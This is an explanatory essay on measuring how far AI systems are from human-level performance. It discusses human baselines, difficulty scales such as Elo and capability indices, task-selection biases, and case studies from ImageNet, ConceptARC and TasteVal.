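# Forecasting AI progress by comparing how hard tasks are for people and for machines

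## What "distance from human level" means

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often want to know when machines will do some kind of work as well as people do. One approach is to measure how hard a set of tasks is for people, give the same tasks to machines, estimate how far the machines are from human level, and project a date from the pace of past progress. Researchers have done this for chess, exams, medical diagnosis, predictions of world events and, more recently, software engineering.

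"Human level" has a definite meaning only when it refers to a particular human standard and a particular task, such as the median adult at mental arithmetic or the best living player at chess. The evidence for the standard is normally a human baseline, the measured performance of a particular group of people on the same tasks the machine attempts. Changing the group or the tasks changes what counts as human level. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the contradiction between headlines about machines and people to these differences. One team compares a model with crowd workers on easy questions, another with specialists on hard ones, and both report a result about "humans".

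### Why a score alone does not give the distance

Suppose that a machine answers 90% of the questions on a test correctly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists published human scores on many of the benchmarks (standard tests) that AI developers use, and a score of 90% would mean something different on each of these:

| Test | People who took it | Their score | Position of a machine at 90% |
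|---|---|---|---|
| VPCT (visual puzzles) | Three volunteers | 100% | Behind ordinary people |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree | 96.8% | Behind educated generalists |
| ScienceQA (school science) | Crowd workers with at least a high-school degree | 88.4% | About level with ordinary adults |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% | Level with an elite performer |
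| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Specialists with doctorates, or working towards them | 81.2% and 69.7% in two groups | Ahead of specialists |

Both groups in the last row were experts in the right field, but their scores differ by more than 11 points. A machine that scored 75% would be above expert level compared with one group and below it compared with the other.

Turning a score into a distance requires knowing where other performances fall on the same scale. The four most useful reference points are the beginner, the typical professional, the best person, and the performance ceiling, which is the best result any person or machine could achieve under the task's scoring. The human range runs from the beginner to the best person. The ceiling may be below 100% because some official answers are wrong or because the outcome depends partly on chance.

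On one test, beginners might score 30%, professionals 85% and the best person 91%, with faulty questions limiting the maximum score to 93%. A machine that scored 90% would outperform the professionals and have little room to improve. On another test, beginners might score 88%, professionals 97% and the best person 99.5%, so a machine that scored 90% would be only slightly better than the beginners.

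The best person is the hardest of the four to locate, because researchers can only report the best person they tested. In *MANBench* (2025), a test that combines text and images, the top participant was a 21-year-old student with experience of programming contests, who averaged 90.48%. The paper notes that this result does not represent the highest expertise in the world, so a machine that beat it could still be worse than the best person.

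### What people mean by "superhuman"

The word "superhuman" has at least three meanings: better than most people, better than most experts, and better than everyone. In 2017, CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists its developers compared it with. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so the program outperformed 99% of humanity almost automatically. It also outperformed most of the experts in the comparison, but not all of them.

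Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) express human level as a percentile in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They propose to test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, give machines the same tasks under the same conditions, and report the share of the sample that a machine outperforms on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. A machine above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone in the sample. A stricter rule would require the machine to equal the sample's maximum, but Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The maximum is a single person's score, and recruiting more people can raise it but not lower it.

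Percentiles can also mislead when the task is specialist work. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray at all, so a machine can reach the 99th percentile of adults and still be worse than a weak radiologist. Even among specialists, the percentile depends on which statistic the researchers rank. *ALE-Bench* (2025) compared models with human entrants in programming contests. OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked in the top 11.8% of people by contest rating, but only in the top 22.3% by average performance. Its results were more uneven than those of people with similar ratings. It reached a very high standard (a performance of 2400 or more) on 5.0% of problems, compared with 4.0% for those people. But it reached a middling standard (1600 or more) on only 32.5% of problems, compared with 56.2% for them.

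Distance from human level also depends on cost. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of ARC-AGI puzzles, visual problems that most people find easy, beating the average crowd worker. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person would charge about $5. Whether this counts as superhuman depends on whether the machine has to match the human price.

### Scales of difficulty

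A difficulty scale orders tasks by how hard they are, so that researchers can place people and machines on it by the tasks they manage. The simplest one counts heads. If a share p of some population can solve a task, Romero and colleagues define the task's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where B is a base that fixes the size of a step. With B = 10, one person in ten solves a task at level 1, one in a hundred a task at level 2, and one in a thousand a task at level 3. Their reference population is the whole world, which no one has ever tested. They therefore take results from real tests and ask large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to estimate how everybody else would have done.

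That works better on some tests than on others. On one set of reasoning tests, the models used a subgroup's success rates to predict those of the full sample, with an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, about half the error from assuming that the subgroup is typical. On an international school test, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The subgroup's unadjusted rates on that test correlated better with the full sample's (about 0.83) than the models' predictions did (0.5 to 0.7), so the adjustment appears to have made the estimates worse.

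Romero and colleagues also found that the size of the step between difficulty levels differs from one ability to another. They started from the levels in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which rate what a question demands without reference to any particular population. If each level up meant that a tenth as many people could answer correctly, the base would be 10 for every ability. They found a base of about 32 for the volume of material in a question, about 17 for attention, about 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension, where the higher levels were hardly harder than the lower ones. Level 4 in one ability is therefore not comparable with level 4 in another until someone has rescaled both.

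Another scale is the time people need to complete a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, labels software tasks by how long skilled people take to finish them. It summarises a machine's performance by its time horizon, the task length at which the machine's chance of success, estimated from a fitted curve, is a stated level such as 50%. Unlike most test scores, time has a true zero and meaningful ratios, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task.

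In games, players supply the scale for one another. An Elo rating is a number inferred from game results, such that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. If one player leads by d points, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 200 gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at around 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882, a range of some 2,080 points. A program at 2500, the rating required for the grandmaster title, has covered 82% of that range, but it would still lose heavily to a player at 2882, against whom the formula gives it an expected score of only 0.10.

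Examiners use a close relative of this formula. Item response theory grew up in educational testing, as a way to compare students who had sat different exams. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In its simplest form,

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

Solving for the probability gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))), the S-shaped logistic curve. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One unit of extra ability raises the chance to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%, with each further unit adding fewer percentage points. Apart from the unit, this is the Elo formula with a question in place of the opponent, and one unit of log-odds corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

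### Joining many tests into one scale

A single test eventually stops distinguishing between the systems that take it, because their scores come close to the ceiling. This is called saturation. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test's designer can postpone saturation only by giving up precision. A thousand questions of equal difficulty measure ability precisely within a narrow band and hardly at all outside it. Varying the difficulty of those questions covers a wider band, but with more noise at every point.

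Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, gets round the limit by joining tests together. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, and it can do so because many models have taken more than one of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

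expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty.

To see how the joining works, suppose model A has taken only an easy test and model B only a hard one, and both scored 50%. Model C has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes equal 1, model C's capability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's, so the hard test is two units harder. Model B must then be two units more capable than model A, even though they took different tests. Epoch's software does this for all models and benchmarks at once, looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores. A model therefore counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, which are themselves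 the ones that capable models do badly on.

A benchmark's slope affects how to interpret a gain in score. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Moving from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same models would appear to improve much faster on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI value means little by itself, so Epoch also publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark.

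The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale by treating groups of human test-takers as if they were further models. In the original paper's units, where GPT-5 scored 2.81, average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in the relevant field 2.54, committees of such experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. The order is sensible, but the gaps between groups are less reliable because most groups are based on only two to four scores. The Lab lists just two for top performers, one from the leading player on GeoBench, a geography test, and one from the mathematics medallist in the table above.

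The order held only because the Lab had removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, most of which were easy for people and hard for machines. With those left in, average humans ranked above experts, because the index bases difficulty on machines' failures and average humans had mostly taken tests that machines used to fail.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a follow-up from the same Lab, estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. At the end of August 2026, it placed the leading models above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, though the Lab thinks this reflects broad recall more than the ability to do science. In long, multi-step computer work, the models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average humans but were still behind experts. These placements are fragile because only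 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, the Lab had to assume in advance that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and four of its ten runs instead placed the models below average humans on the puzzles. On this evidence, a single number for "distance from human level" hides the fact that models are ahead of experts in some abilities and behind them in others.

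### What "twice as good" would require

Scales differ in how much arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal amounts, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the scale's zero point is set by convention. Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as length or temperature in kelvins.

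The percentage of correct answers is a ratio scale for correct answers, but usually only an ordinal scale for skill. Someone who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better, because a different choice of questions would have produced a different ratio. Elo ratings come closer to supporting such comparisons. They form an interval scale for the odds of winning, on which every 120 points doubles the odds against any opponent, so "twice as good at chess" could be defined as a 120-point lead. Few people would accept that definition, because it would make the best engines, which practically never lose to a person, thousands or millions of times better than people.

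The choice of scale can change a forecast even when the measurements are the same. Suppose that a machine's accuracy rose from 80% to 90% in the past year and the target is 95%. If accuracy keeps rising in a straight line, the machine will reach the target in six months. If the error rate, which halved from 20% to 10%, keeps halving every year, it will take a full year. If the log-odds of a correct answer keep rising in a straight line, it will take about eleven months.

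Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains in raw score have to shrink near the top. A 2017 review of progress in games, speech, translation and vision since the rise of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, originally concluded that image recognition was slowing down as it neared human accuracy. Its author added a correction after readers objected. Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, results in the ImageNet competition, the main contest in image recognition, had improved at a roughly steady pace from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

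Some slowdowns show up on a logarithmic axis as well as a linear one. In the same review, the best error rate at reading handwritten digits fell from between 0.7% and 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, then took far longer to halve again, perhaps because the remaining digits were close to illegible.

### Whether capability has a good vertical axis

Several writers use such cases to object to charts of AI progress in general. Vaintrob points out in *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* that a typical benchmark is a mixed set of tasks with a rule for adding up the results. Its designers decide how many tasks to include at each difficulty, often without much principle, and those decisions stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

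Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one did, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one missing skill that 60 similar problems happened to need. The score is the same in both cases, so finding out which happened requires looking at the individual problems. In Vaintrob's view, scores on mixed sets of problems can rank models loosely and mark milestones, but they cannot support claims that progress is speeding up or that machines are halfway to a given goal.

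Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, extends the objection to the more refined scales. A test score is linked to the trait the test measures, and that trait is linked to capability in the world, which is what people care about. Claims about order hold if both links are decent, but claims about the size of differences require both to be nearly exact.

Lewis argues that the ECI does not have them, because its intervals come from assuming that the logistic curve is right for every benchmark, much as IQ's intervals come from fitting test results to a bell curve. Chess had enough data to test such an assumption. Its rating system moved from a curve based on the normal distribution to the logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the older curve predicted. AI benchmark data do not settle which curve is right. The logistic curve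 and a clipped straight line fit the scores behind the index about equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress among those models was roughly two to three times as fast as among the others. Lewis argues that part of this apparent acceleration may come from the benchmarks, because test designers introduced many reasoning-heavy ones at about the same time, and benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Lewis concedes that the data fit a real acceleration just as well. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, which is consistent with Lewis's explanation.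 Epoch's explanation is that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted.

The obvious reply is to choose units that people already understand. Vaintrob exempts time horizons from the criticism for this reason. A manager knows roughly what a two-hour task is without any statistics. Vaintrob is also less critical of Elo ratings, whose units come from the game itself.

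Human time has drawn objections too. One is that, although the unit is clear, it is not clear which function of it to plot. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single update would outweigh all earlier progress in the history of computing. On a logarithmic axis it is about 1.3 doublings, which is a large step but of an ordinary kind. Another objection is that a task's length depends on who does it. METR's own engineers finished some tasks from METR's code about ten times faster than the outsiders it had hired, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a stated kind of person. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* adds that human time describes differences between people poorly. For example, it is hard to say what time horizon Isaac Newton had.

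The objection about Newton is weaker than it seems for forecasting, because time is used there to label tasks, and it can rank software jobs usefully without explaining genius. The objection about whose time is measured is stronger, because the choice of people can change a machine's position by a factor of several. Stating which group was timed partly addresses this.

The gap can also be measured as a handicap, meaning the head start the weaker side needs for an even contest. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* is an amateur's account of playing the engine Stockfish with some of the engine's pieces removed. The amateur, rated about 1100, won about 2% of games when Stockfish played without a rook, came out about even when it played without both bishops, and won about 90% when it played without the queen. For anyone who knows how the pieces move, a gap of two bishops is easier to grasp than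 a gap of more than 2,000 Elo points, which takes some arithmetic to interpret.

Like human time, the unit changes with the person who uses it, because better players make more of extra material. The amateur lost every game in which the engine gave up only a knight, while a grandmaster with the same advantage won 80% of games against another strong engine, Komodo. The unit also depends on how the engine was prepared. Stockfish is designed for the normal starting position, and programs tuned to play with missing pieces do much better in these games.

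Lewis suggests using specifics, and money where a broad summary is unavoidable, because what customers will pay for a better model at least measures something people care about. Lewis also allows that the study of AI may be where the study of heat was before physicists had a theory of temperature, when mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between their fixed points. One reader of Lewis's essay replied that even the modern temperature scale is partly a convention, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers work with it anyway, by checking whether the quantities they can measure predict the outcomes they need. A difficulty scale used for forecasting can meet the same standard without measuring capability in general. It has to compare people and machines on the same tasks, and past progress along it has to have been regular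 enough to extrapolate.

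## Choosing the tasks and measuring people on them

Any comparison of people and machines starts with a list of tasks, but machines do not master those tasks in order of how hard people find them. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, so people do both without noticing the effort, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it.

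The same mismatch appears within single tests. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) sorted the mistakes that a program called GoogLeNet and a trained person made on the same 1,500 photographs. About 21% of the program's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on the stem of a flower, and none of the person's did. Failing to tell similar species apart, including more than 120 breeds of dog, accounted for 37% of the person's mistakes but only 7% of the program's.

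Puzzles that are hard for people are not always hard for models. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents 480 test items based on 16 simple concepts. Each item shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's o3 with people on these items. People did best at cleaning up a cluttered grid, with 89% correct, but this was o3's worst concept, at 47%. On counting, people got 61% correct and o3 got 80%. Across the 16 concepts, Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between how hard the concepts were for people and for the models.

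If difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are that loosely related, the measured distance depends heavily on which tasks the designer picks. Burnell and colleagues advise including both tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines and tasks that challenge the most capable people. They do not say how many of each to include, although the proportions can change the measured distance.

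### Two ways a task list can mislead

Test designers often want a test that current machines cannot pass, so they keep the tasks that machines fail. Suppose some kind of work consists of 1,000 tasks, and people complete 90% of them. A machine always completes 700, completes another 200 half the time, and never completes the last 100. It will score about 80%, ten points behind people. A designer then keeps only the 200 or so tasks that the machine failed. If people find these no harder than the rest, they still score 90%, while the machine's recorded score is zero because of how the tasks were chosen. The measured gap has grown from 10 points to 90, although neither people nor the machine have changed in ability.

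The selection also creates false progress. About half of the 200 failures were on tasks the machine can sometimes do but failed by bad luck. If the same machine is run on the new test again, it will pass about 50 of the 200 tasks and score 25%. A chart of the two results would show rapid improvement even though the machine had not changed.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, collected 68 ImageNet images on which several top models had made mistakes that most people would find obvious. The set works well as a check on those mistakes, which is what they intended it for. But one of the models they studied was 97.9% accurate on the 20,000 images they started from, so a low score on the 68 doesn't show how far that model was from people at recognising images in general.

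Choosing tasks that are easy to check overstates how well machines do compared with people, because developers can train a machine on such tasks automatically and the machine can test its own answers as it works. Suppose a computer can check 60% of a job's tasks, and on those the machine succeeds 90% of the time and people 85%. On the other 40%, which need someone's judgement, the machine succeeds 50% of the time and people 80%. A test built from the checkable tasks puts the machine 5 points ahead, but on the whole job it scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%, which is 9 points behind people's 83%.

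*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model plans experiments in AI research. It reports a compute multiplier, which is the computing human experts need to reach a given score divided by the computing the model needs to reach it. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to score, then rewrote four of them so that the model could no longer see how its work would be scored. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had not worked under the harder conditions, and presumably they would have done worse too, so the drops overstate how far the models fell behind people.

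However, both models lost a similar proportion, and a bias that halves every model's result shifts the whole curve down without changing its slope. At TasteVal's recent pace, with multipliers doubling every three months, a halving means machines reach the human mark three months later. At the earlier pace, with a doubling every 14 months, the delay would have been 14 months. A bias that grew or shrank from one model to the next would be worse, because it would also change the slope.

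To avoid both biases, researchers should sample tasks from the work itself before anyone knows which ones machines can do or which are convenient to mark. That is expensive, and for most kinds of work nobody has a complete list to sample from. Burnell and colleagues add that the tasks should be kept private, so that models cannot have seen the answers in training, and checked by an independent party.

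### Choosing the people

Researchers have not been very careful about measuring human performance. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used the literature on measurement and AI evaluation to develop a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They turned it into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and machines, even though developers often use them to claim superhuman performance.

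McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should publish when it tests a model for dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. For human baselines, they ask the developer to report who the people were, how it recruited and motivated them, what they scored, and how their test differed from the machine's. If there was no human baseline, they ask the developer to explain why and offer another point of comparison. Each of these details about the baseline can shift it by more than machines improve in a year.

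Training has the clearest effect on how well people score. In the ImageNet contest, the entrant sees a photograph and names up to five of 1,000 categories, and the answer counts as correct if the official label is among them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19% for five people who tried this without preparation. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people who had practised. The one who had trained on 100 images got 12.0% wrong, and the one who had trained on 500 got 5.1% wrong. Nearly half of the less practised person's mistakes happened because the right category had not come to mind. From 2012 to 2014, the winning programs' error rate fell from 16.4% to 6.7%, a smaller drop than the difference between the unprepared volunteers' median and the better-trained person's error rate.

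The number of people tested matters most when estimating the top of the human range. A random sample of 100 adults has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of including nobody from the top 1% of the population, so it reveals little about where the 99th percentile lies. The median is easier to estimate, because the median of a sample of 100 will usually fall between the population's 40th and 60th percentiles, and that of a sample of 1,000 between about the 47th and 53rd.

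The effects of pay and motivation are harder to see in the results. Moskvichev and colleagues recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites for small paid jobs. They noticed that pretending to fail a puzzle was always quicker than trying to solve it. They therefore excluded 55 people, all from Mechanical Turk, who wrote empty or nonsensical explanations of their solutions, and 12 who failed at least two very simple puzzles. The remaining 415 averaged 91%. If the 67 excluded people had been kept and had all scored zero, the worst case, the average would have been about 78%. An "average human" score can therefore depend on how strictly researchers exclude people who were not trying.

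Treating people and machines equally can mean giving both the same tools and inputs, or giving each the ones that suit it. Burnell and colleagues ask for identical conditions, including the same access to tools, but they also want to test a machine with whatever tools its developer has built into it. They acknowledge that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. In the ConceptARC comparison, people saw pictures while the models normally received grids of numbers. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the pictures instead, its score fell from 77% to 6%, or to 29% if it could write programs to analyse them. This put o3 far behind people, although it was slightly ahead of them when it received grids. The comparison that uses different formats is usually more relevant to forecasting what machines will do at work, since an employer can choose the format, but it needs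 a note saying that the formats differed.

Familiarity with the material also affects the result, and it made a tenfold difference for some of the tasks METR timed. Time limits matter too. The volunteers for AI Impacts had no time limit, so each stopped when they ran out of patience.

### The mean, the median and the best attempt

After people attempt the tasks, researchers have to reduce their results to a single human score. The mean and the median both describe typical performance, but they differ when a few people do much better or worse than the rest. Some studies use the best attempt instead, which gives a higher score from the same results.

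If each person has a chance p of completing a task, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of k people completes it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each person independently has a 60% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one person solves it is 1 − 0.4² = 84% with two people and 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% with five. Taking the best of several graded scores similarly raises the human result. On average, the best of k people drawn at random outscores a fraction k/(k + 1) of the population they come from.

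| People per task | Chance that at least one succeeds, if each succeeds 60% of the time | Expected best score, if scores follow a bell curve with mean 70 and standard deviation 10 | Average percentile of the best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70 | 50th |
| 2 | 84% | 75.6 | 67th |
| 5 | 99% | 81.6 | 83rd |

A machine that completed 80% of these tasks would score well above a typical person, slightly below the better of two people and far below the best of five.

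Real people's mistakes overlap, which makes the effect smaller. In Russakovsky and colleagues' study, two trained people both labelled 204 of the photographs. One missed 11 (5.4%) and the other missed 24 (11.8%). If their mistakes had been independent, both people would have missed only one or two of the same photographs. They both missed five, two of which had wrong official labels. Counting a photograph as correct if either person got it right gives an error rate of 2.4%. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same photographs was 4.9%, lower than either person's but higher than the pair's.

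The pair's 2.4% also relies on hindsight, because two people looking at a photograph together would have to decide which of them was right and would sometimes choose wrongly. The best attempt is a reasonable benchmark if the aim is to estimate what people could achieve, or if the machine also gets several attempts and keeps the best in the same way. But comparing the best of several people with a machine's average makes the machine look further behind than a one-to-one comparison would.

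### Ordinary adults or prepared specialists

Two designs from 2026 make nearly opposite choices. In the first, which is still only a proposal, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a representative sample of adults. They require an upper secondary education because real situations call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults, and often through schooling. This kind of sample suits broad faculties such as memory and attention, where almost everyone can attempt the tasks and the differences between people are informative.

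The other is TasteVal, which needs specialists because most adults could not begin its tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research problems, such as choosing the best text on which to train a small language model. They recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant areas, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each person to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

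The person or model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same one for everybody, writes and runs the code. This separates planning from programming. Each attempt has 40 hours on a single high-end chip. If the best human attempt needs all 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reaches that score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72), GPT-6 Astra (1.60) and Claude Opus 5.0 (1.29) also came out ahead of the experts, but their intervals all include 1, so they may have been no better. The intervals are wide because there are only eight problems, and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude from one problem to another.

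The lead is much smaller in final scores. Measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, Opus 5.5's final scores were on average 1.14 times as good as the best human ones. Improvements become hard to find late in an attempt, so a model can reach the experts' final score in half the time and then get only slightly beyond it. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the final score relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

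Parts of this design make the human baseline hard to match. The specialists made 24 attempts at eight problems, and the baseline uses the best attempt at each. That is the best of three on average, or about the 75th percentile of the specialists recruited. The models' figures are instead averages over six attempts per problem. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a person, so equal budgets would allow about 32 model attempts for each human one.

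Other parts of the setup may have held people back. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which many researchers now do every day. They also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. An automatic monitor returned experiment descriptions that were too vague 5.6 times per human attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. It rejected people's descriptions at a 69% lower rate in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that rejections did not use up chip time, so this is not clear evidence that the setup hurt people's scores. But the falling rejection rate suggests that a second attempt by the same people would have gone more smoothly.

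On balance, TasteVal is good evidence that the leading models can compete with well-prepared specialists at planning small, quickly scored experiments. It does not test the choice of which problems to work on. The people who did best measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Fable 5.1 was less careful and rarely repeated an experiment to check.

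### How one person's 5.1% became human level

The best-known human baseline in AI came from a much smaller effort. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people on ImageNet, and the more practised one got 5.1% of 1,500 photographs wrong. GoogLeNet, the best program of 2014, got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues presented the 5.1% as the error rate of a trained annotator, and they expected that specialists in animal species, or more practice, would lower it.

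In 2015 a network reached an error rate of about 4.5% on ImageNet. AI Impacts used 5.1% as its benchmark for trained people, so it dates superhuman performance to that year. It also notes that nobody knows how well a talented and dedicated person would do, because few people label ImageNet photographs.

The gap between the person and the network was small enough that it could be due to chance. The person was tested on 1,500 photographs, which gives their error rate a 95% interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, and the network's 4.5% falls within it. The network's figure also came from a different set of photographs. The interval reflects only the chance in which photographs the person saw. It doesn't account for differences between trained people, and the only other one tested had scored 12.0%.

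Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with more people and better labels. Three of them spent months checking the predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images. They found that about a fifth of the images had more than one valid label. A photograph of a desk may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mug, but the original label names only one of them. Allowing five guesses had partly hidden this problem but created another. Someone who sees a turtle can name all five of ImageNet's kinds of turtle and be sure to be marked correct. Shankar and colleagues therefore allowed only one answer and accepted any valid label.

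Five people then trained for the test by practising on groups of similar animals, writing a 400-page guide to the categories and taking advice on dog breeds. On 1,000 images from the original set they scored 91.9%, 94.7%, 95.7%, 96.2% and 97.3%. The best model scored 95.5%, which was clearly below the best person's score, slightly above the people's mean (95.2%) and slightly below their median (95.7%). All of these figures have a margin of error of one or two points, so the differences from the mean and median are too small to be conclusive.

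Shankar and colleagues also tested the people and the models on new photographs, which other researchers had collected by the original method. The people's scores changed by less than one point, while the models' fell by 5 to 8 points. The best model dropped to 89.6%, below all five people, whose scores ranged from 91.1% to 96.7%. Shankar and colleagues also calculated that their five people were 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Those claims look about five years premature judged by the original photographs, and more than that judged by the new ones.

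The 2020 baseline has its own weaknesses. All five participants co-wrote the study and helped decide which labels counted as correct, which may have favoured them. Three had seen the test images during the earlier labelling, although they then avoided them for six months. Memory does not seem to have helped much, since one of the two people who had never seen the images scored highest.

Later corrections favoured the machines. Vasudevan and colleagues took a large model that scored 96.3% under the 2020 labels and had five experts review all 676 of its apparent mistakes. In 298 cases, or 44%, the panel decided that the model was right, that the image was unclear or that the official label was wrong. In one case, the model had answered "bagel" and the label was "dough". The review raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%. The best person scored 97.3%, but the two figures are comparable only if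 that person's mistakes get an equally generous review. About 41% of the model's remaining mistakes were ones that most people would not make.

Faulty labels can also exaggerate progress. *Are we done with ImageNet?* collected new human labels and found that recent models' gains were substantially smaller on these than on the original labels, which suggests that the models had partly learned the quirks of the original labelling process. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Many later tests also contain wrong labels.

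### Why ConceptARC has two human scores

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports human accuracy on ConceptARC as 91%, while Beger and colleagues report 73%. Both figures come from the 2023 study by Moskvichev and colleagues, and they differ mainly because of the number of guesses counted. The original study allowed three guesses per item and counted the item as solved if any of them was correct. Beger and colleagues used unpublished data from the study to count only first guesses. They also mention only participants from Prolific, whereas the original sample included workers from Mechanical Turk, so the groups may differ slightly.

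If the groups were the same, about two-thirds of the people who first got an item wrong solved it on the second or third guess (18 of the 27 percentage points). Three independent guesses, each with a 73% chance of being right, would have given a 98% success rate, so some people were evidently stuck on some items. Many of the other errors were slips. Moskvichev and colleagues found that people often made careless errors, such as drawing a grid one row too large, or understood the idea but misapplied it.

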